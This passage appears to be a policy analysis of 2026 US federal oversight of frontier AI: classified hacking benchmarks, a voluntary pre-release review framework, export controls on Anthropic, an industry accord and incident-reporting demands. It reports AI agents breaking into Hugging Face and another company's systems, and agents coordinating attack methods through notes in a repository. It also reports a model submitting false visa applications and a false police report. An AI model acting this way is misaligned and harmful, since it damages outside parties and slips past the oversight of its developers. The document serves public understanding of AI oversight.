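Officials had until 1 August to develop a classified set of benchmarks to test how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a *covered frontier model*. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires the director to consult other officials first, and lets the government share its assessments with developers "as appropriate".

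This approach avoids one weakness of the 2023 order, which used training compute as a rough measure of ability. It could cover a small, efficient model that is very good at hacking and leave out a huge one that is bad at it. But officials can test a model only after it exists, and a company cannot work out its score in advance if the tests are secret. There are good reasons to keep the test tasks secret, because publishing them might reveal the NSA's techniques and would let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to justify not telling companies roughly what level of ability would make a model covered.

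The same officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development was likely to be covered. The developer could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. A power company with early access could use the model to find and fix flaws in its software before criminals had the model too. The order also required the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to check reported software flaws and help distribute the repairs.

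A rejected draft from May allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. The final version added the secretary of commerce to the officials who had to be consulted, but the Commerce Department still had a smaller role than in 2024, when it received all the reports. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security now led the work.

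The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. Northfield, the imaginary developer, plans to release its latest model on 10 January 2027. If it gave trusted partners the model on 10 December, the government's access could start on 10 November at the earliest. Under the quarterly rule that BIS proposed in 2024, Northfield would have had to report the training run by 15 April, nearly seven months earlier. But federal testers would have the model itself, whereas BIS would have had only Northfield's account of it. Thirty days is also a maximum, so Northfield could offer two days or none.

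Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot use the framework as a legal basis for licensing, but the clause does not rule out blocking a release under other laws, and section 5 of the order expressly preserves officials' powers under those laws.

*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, called the order "voluntary in form" but said it could have mandatory effects. The firm also called the order the administration's first direct engagement with pre-release model testing, which overlooks the Commerce Department's agreements with developers up to May 2026.

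The Congressional Research Service said the framework could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. It also said participating companies might face more probing questions about their training data and red-team results. The government could therefore get some of the information that BIS had demanded in 2024, but only from companies willing to give it.

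National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, signed on 5 June, offered another way to obtain test results. It directed defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to work with industry on the security of AI technology and data centers. The Congressional Research Service says this work could include joint testing.

### Export controls against Anthropic

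On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from sharing its two most powerful models with foreign nationals. Export controls usually restrict what a company may send abroad, but they can also restrict foreigners' access to technology inside the United States. Anthropic had customers in many countries and, presumably, many foreign users at American companies.

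*The Captured Exception*, a personal newsletter by harmoniousdiscourse, says Anthropic turned the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The Congressional Research Service describes the administration as "requiring Anthropic to suspend access". The two accounts differ on whether the government ordered a shutdown or imposed a condition that Anthropic could meet only by shutting down. The Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 1 July, 19 days after imposing it, and Anthropic restored the models.

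The action did not contradict the wording of the June order, since the department relied on export law and not on the new framework. The framework did not exist yet, so Anthropic could not have avoided the restriction by volunteering its models for review. But the episode changed what a developer could reasonably understand by "voluntary", because a company deciding whether to cooperate now knew that the government had another way to take a model off the market within days.

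Under the Defense Production Act's reporting rules, officials could have demanded Anthropic's test results but could not have kept a model from anyone. The Commerce Department used export controls to interrupt the sale of two models without first collecting a safety test report.

The government took a milder approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and the company did so. The request was not an order, but the action against Anthropic had shown what could happen to a developer if officials opposed its release. Outsiders cannot tell how much this influenced OpenAI, which may also have had its own reasons for a gradual release.

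In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute had used almost the same phrase in August. He had testified against Biden's reporting requirement in 2024, but he now expected Trump's approach to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*).

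"Licensing" fairly describes the pressure on the largest developers, but not the industry as a whole. Under an ordinary licensing system, every company in a defined group must apply, and applicants can read the criteria and usually appeal a refusal. Most AI companies in 2026 released models without seeking approval. The few that attracted official attention had less certainty than a license applicant would, because they did not know what standard their models had to meet.

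### The framework shown in August

The administration finished the framework in time for a White House meeting on Tuesday 4 August. An official confirmed this before the meeting but would not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at the White House that day, and those present agreed to the arrangement. But a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework itself. Companies had seen a draft and sent back edits. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that officials did not allow anyone at the meeting to scan or photograph the final version, so even the companies that took part relied largely on memory.

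The administration said it did not plan to publish the framework. The June order calls for classified benchmarks but does not say that the framework must be secret. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner listed unanswered questions about it, including which models it covered and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Some sharing evidently continued, since the UK's AI Security Institute published its tests of two GPT-6 models in December.

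The framework is known only through people who saw it or heard about it. They say it covers models that are closed (users cannot download them), have state-of-the-art abilities, and pose a national security risk. Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined the last two conditions. One of Axios' sources said the government was in effect relying on companies to recognize a new frontier model when they built one.

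This trigger is much vaguer than the 2023 order's compute threshold, which a developer could check in advance. The reported description also fits awkwardly with the June order, which directed the NSA's director to set a threshold based on hacking ability. Officials may plan to use the broad description to decide which models to test and the benchmarks to decide which of those are covered, but they have not said so.

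Officials reportedly asked for models as close as possible to the release version, rather than early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training). Later training can change a model's abilities and what it refuses to do, so tests of a near-final model are more relevant to what customers will use. But the government then sees the model late, when the company has probably set a launch date and a serious problem would be expensive to fix.

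Officials from several agencies would carry out the review together. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited access. Nolan takes this to mean that the developer's own staff could lose some use of the model while the government examined it. If so, the review could disrupt the developer's work, because AI companies use unreleased models for their own programming and research. The review would also address the risk of a powerful model doing harm inside a company before anyone outside has access to it, which the 2024 requirement hardly addressed.

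Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal AI rules, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency that people can see and question. Other lawmakers criticized the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc", according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026).

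In 2026 both the rules and the companies' answers were secret. In 2024, under Biden's requirement, only the answers were secret, and the thresholds, the subjects of the reports and the proposed deadlines were public. The attorneys general who opposed that requirement had still complained of a "governmental black box".

### Open-weight models and smaller developers

The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. In one respect, early review would be most useful for these models, because the developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a company discovers that criminals are using a model on its own servers, it can add a filter or turn the model off.

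The exclusion also covers the foreign models that most worry American officials, those from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. This may make little difference, since those companies were unlikely to give the NSA unreleased models. Officials can download the models on the day of release and test them then, as the Commerce Department's center has done with DeepSeek's. Excluding American open-weight models matters more, because their developers might have agreed to take part.

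Smaller and open-source developers disagreed about whether the exclusion would help them. Some observers thought it would, by sparing them a month of review while they tried to catch up with the leaders. Others feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Some companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

The fear of losing customers is plausible for sales to banks, hospitals and government contractors, which often choose suppliers partly on their security credentials. But customers would need to know which models have been through the review, and the framework's secrecy makes that harder. The large developers probably get a bigger advantage from being consulted, because they could comment on the draft and have at least some idea of what officials will ask for.

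### The Hugging Face breach

A security incident in July exposed a different gap. On 16 July Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions by itself, such as running programs and visiting websites. Five days later, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. They were running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, and had behaved unexpectedly during an internal test.

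According to Nolan, OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents struggling with security tasks started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial attack methods and handed over work. Nolan also reports similar cases at other companies. During a test of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, for example, a contractor's mistake gave the model internet access, and it broke into another company's system and made changes there.

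The framework was poorly suited to finding this kind of problem because its review was designed for models nearly ready for release, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was still in internal testing. Axios reported in September that the final framework also had no process for companies to report such incidents publicly. Congress had not passed a law on the subject, and existing state laws did not cover an event like this one.

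Biden's requirement might not have covered the escape either. Companies had to report how their models performed in red-team tests of hacking, but an escape from a test may not count as a test result. The 2024 proposed rule would have let BIS ask about the escape under its open-ended fourth topic, the safety and reliability of models. But BIS would have had to think to ask, and OpenAI would then have had 30 days to answer.

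### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September Trump met AI executives at the White House and signed a one-page agreement with six of them, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Its full title was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists what each company agreed to have:

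- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor that assesses them; and
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

The controls must also stop models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. This requirement seems to be a response to the summer's incidents.

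The accord provides for stronger supervision within companies than the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which included no auditor or board committee, but it does less to inform outsiders. In 2023 companies promised to publish reports on major new models and to share information about dangerous abilities with governments. Under the accord's four layers, findings go instead to the company's own board.

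Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord created no new regulatory requirements. It sets no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standard they should use, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Trump unserious about the risks of AI. According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law.

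The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It tells agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition of the new term within 60 days. It did not create a reporting duty. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, but in federal documents of late 2026 the word may refer to ordinary software.

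On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report to him, or until about 1 February 2027. Among other things, it will consider whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Trump linked the task force to the accord, but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the companies' promises.

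### The demand of 9 October

The task force acted before issuing its own report. On Thursday 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 applications for temporary visas through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and an official said that its systems were not compromised. This account comes from Aydogan (2026), *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, which is based on reporting by Axios. The Polish news site RMF24 reported that Claude had also sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a killing (*Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*).

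The next day Anthropic published a report on several incidents, and the task force issued a statement to the whole industry. The task force called notifying those affected and repairing the damage a national security obligation. It told companies to report incidents promptly, help the organizations they had harmed and cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. It warned that it would not tolerate late reports or inadequate repairs.

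Neither Aydogan nor RMF24 mentions any law behind the demand, and both note that the statement included no penalties for ignoring it. The president's officials cannot create a legal duty for private companies by announcing one. They need a statute, or a regulation based on a statute. Without either, a company that failed to report would have broken no identified rule, although it might have angered officials who had other ways to hurt its business.

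Clayton himself undermined the claim that reporting was already compulsory. In a television interview on 17 October, he said that the government should be "the cop on the beat" and that developers were responsible for what their products did. But MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026) reports that the task force was still considering mandatory reporting and working on a process for it. The 9 October statement is therefore best read as a strong warning, issued before officials had decided what the rule should be.

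Some existing criminal laws might apply to what an AI agent does. The June order directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal hacking law generally requires intent, and a developer whose agent left a test environment and broke into a computer probably did not intend the break-in. Such laws also punish the act without requiring the company to report it.

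The demand also left open which incidents companies would have to report and how quickly. The attack on Hugging Face was clearly a security incident, but the visa applications were less clearly one because they went through a form that anyone could use. If 20 unwanted forms count, a company running millions of agents may have something to report every day, and officials could miss a serious break-in among the trivial errors. The reported statement gave no number of days. Anthropic found the incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, which would probably have met a 15-day deadline like California's but not a 72-hour one like New York's. Neither deadline would have revealed the May application much sooner, because Anthropic did not notice it for about four months.

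### The government's testing center in late 2026

These developments left an uncertain role for the Commerce Department's testing center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said on 8 November that a White House office had recently asked the center's officials to report to it informally. The article relied on two anonymous former government officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

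Critics feared that political appointees might change or suppress test results to please the technology industry. The Associated Press reported no case of this. Others thought that closer ties to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The center also had weaknesses unrelated to the new arrangement. Collin Burns's successor as director resigned within months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The center had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, and in August members of Congress started asking why. The lack of published assessments affects outsiders more immediately than the informal reporting does, because they can no longer compare the government's findings with a company's own claims.

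Testing agents is also harder than testing the chatbots of 2024. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. To find out whether the agent made a serious mistake, they must examine every step it took. An agent could complete a task by breaking into a website, and a report that gave only its success rate would not show the break-in.

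Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked what government testing was for if companies were also setting up internal teams and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit an outside evaluator's access or replace the evaluator. A government center is not paid by the developer, but under the 2026 framework it still needs the developer to provide the model.

### No use of the Defense Production Act

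No publicly known federal measure of 2026 uses the Defense Production Act to obtain safety tests from AI companies. The June order does not mention the Act. Companies join the framework and the September accord voluntarily, so neither requires a power to compel. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June, and the October demand had no stated legal basis. The Pentagon threatened Anthropic with the Act in February, but it wanted to use Claude on its own terms, not to obtain test results.

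The government could still use the Act. Clayton's task force is to recommend ways to improve the federal response to incidents under existing authorities, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). One of those authorities is section 705, under which BIS could send the leading developers a compulsory questionnaire about break-ins by their agents. The questionnaire would define an incident and set a deadline. BIS would have to show that the answers helped it administer the Act. It might argue that defense manufacturers need to know whether the agents they buy are safe to run on their networks.

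That route would work against Clayton's demand that Anthropic be fully open with the public as well as with those affected, because Section 705 would restrict what officials could publish from the answers. The section would not stop a company from publishing its own account.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to put testing or reporting into law, but none of the proposals appears to have been enacted by early December 2026.

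The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 (H.R. 6356) would go beyond Biden's requirement by making evaluations compulsory for certain models before deployment.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is closer to a frontier safety law. In June 2026 it was a discussion draft, which lawmakers circulate for comment before introducing a bill. The Congressional Research Service describes it as covering transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identifies its sponsors as Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Obernolte had challenged Commerce Secretary Raimondo in 2024 over using the Defense Production Act for AI, so his draft shows that some opponents of Biden's method did not object to federal rules as such but wanted Congress to write them. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal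 framework on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order.

By August, Trahan was also a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, which would place oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal system. This could give the NSA a smaller role and allow more public scrutiny than the White House framework.

A law of this kind would settle the doubts about legal authority that applied to the 2024 requirement and still apply to the October demand. It could also define an incident and set a penalty large enough to matter to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. But as with the DPA Modernization Act, supporters will have to start again if Congress does not pass a bill by early January. Trump has also ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista, so supporters might need enough votes to override a veto.

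### The 2024 and 2026 arrangements compared

| | Requirement of January 2024 (ended January 2025) | Voluntary framework of August 2026 | Incident demand of 9 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Developing or planning a model above 10^26 operations, or having a very large computing cluster; a lower threshold for biological models | Under the June order, hacking ability above a classified threshold; reportedly limited to closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a security risk | A security incident involving a company's AI model, with no published definition |
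| Content | Training plans, protection of model weights, red-team results, and the location and power of clusters | Access to the model itself, for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it | Notice of the incident, and repair of the harm |
| Recipient | BIS | Officials from several agencies | The government and the organizations affected; no single reporting office named |
| Legal basis | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | The 2026 order, with no power to compel companies | None cited |
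| Penalty | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for willful refusal | None | None stated |
| Secrecy | Public thresholds and subjects; confidential answers | Unpublished framework and classified benchmarks | No confidentiality rule announced; officials demanded openness from Anthropic |
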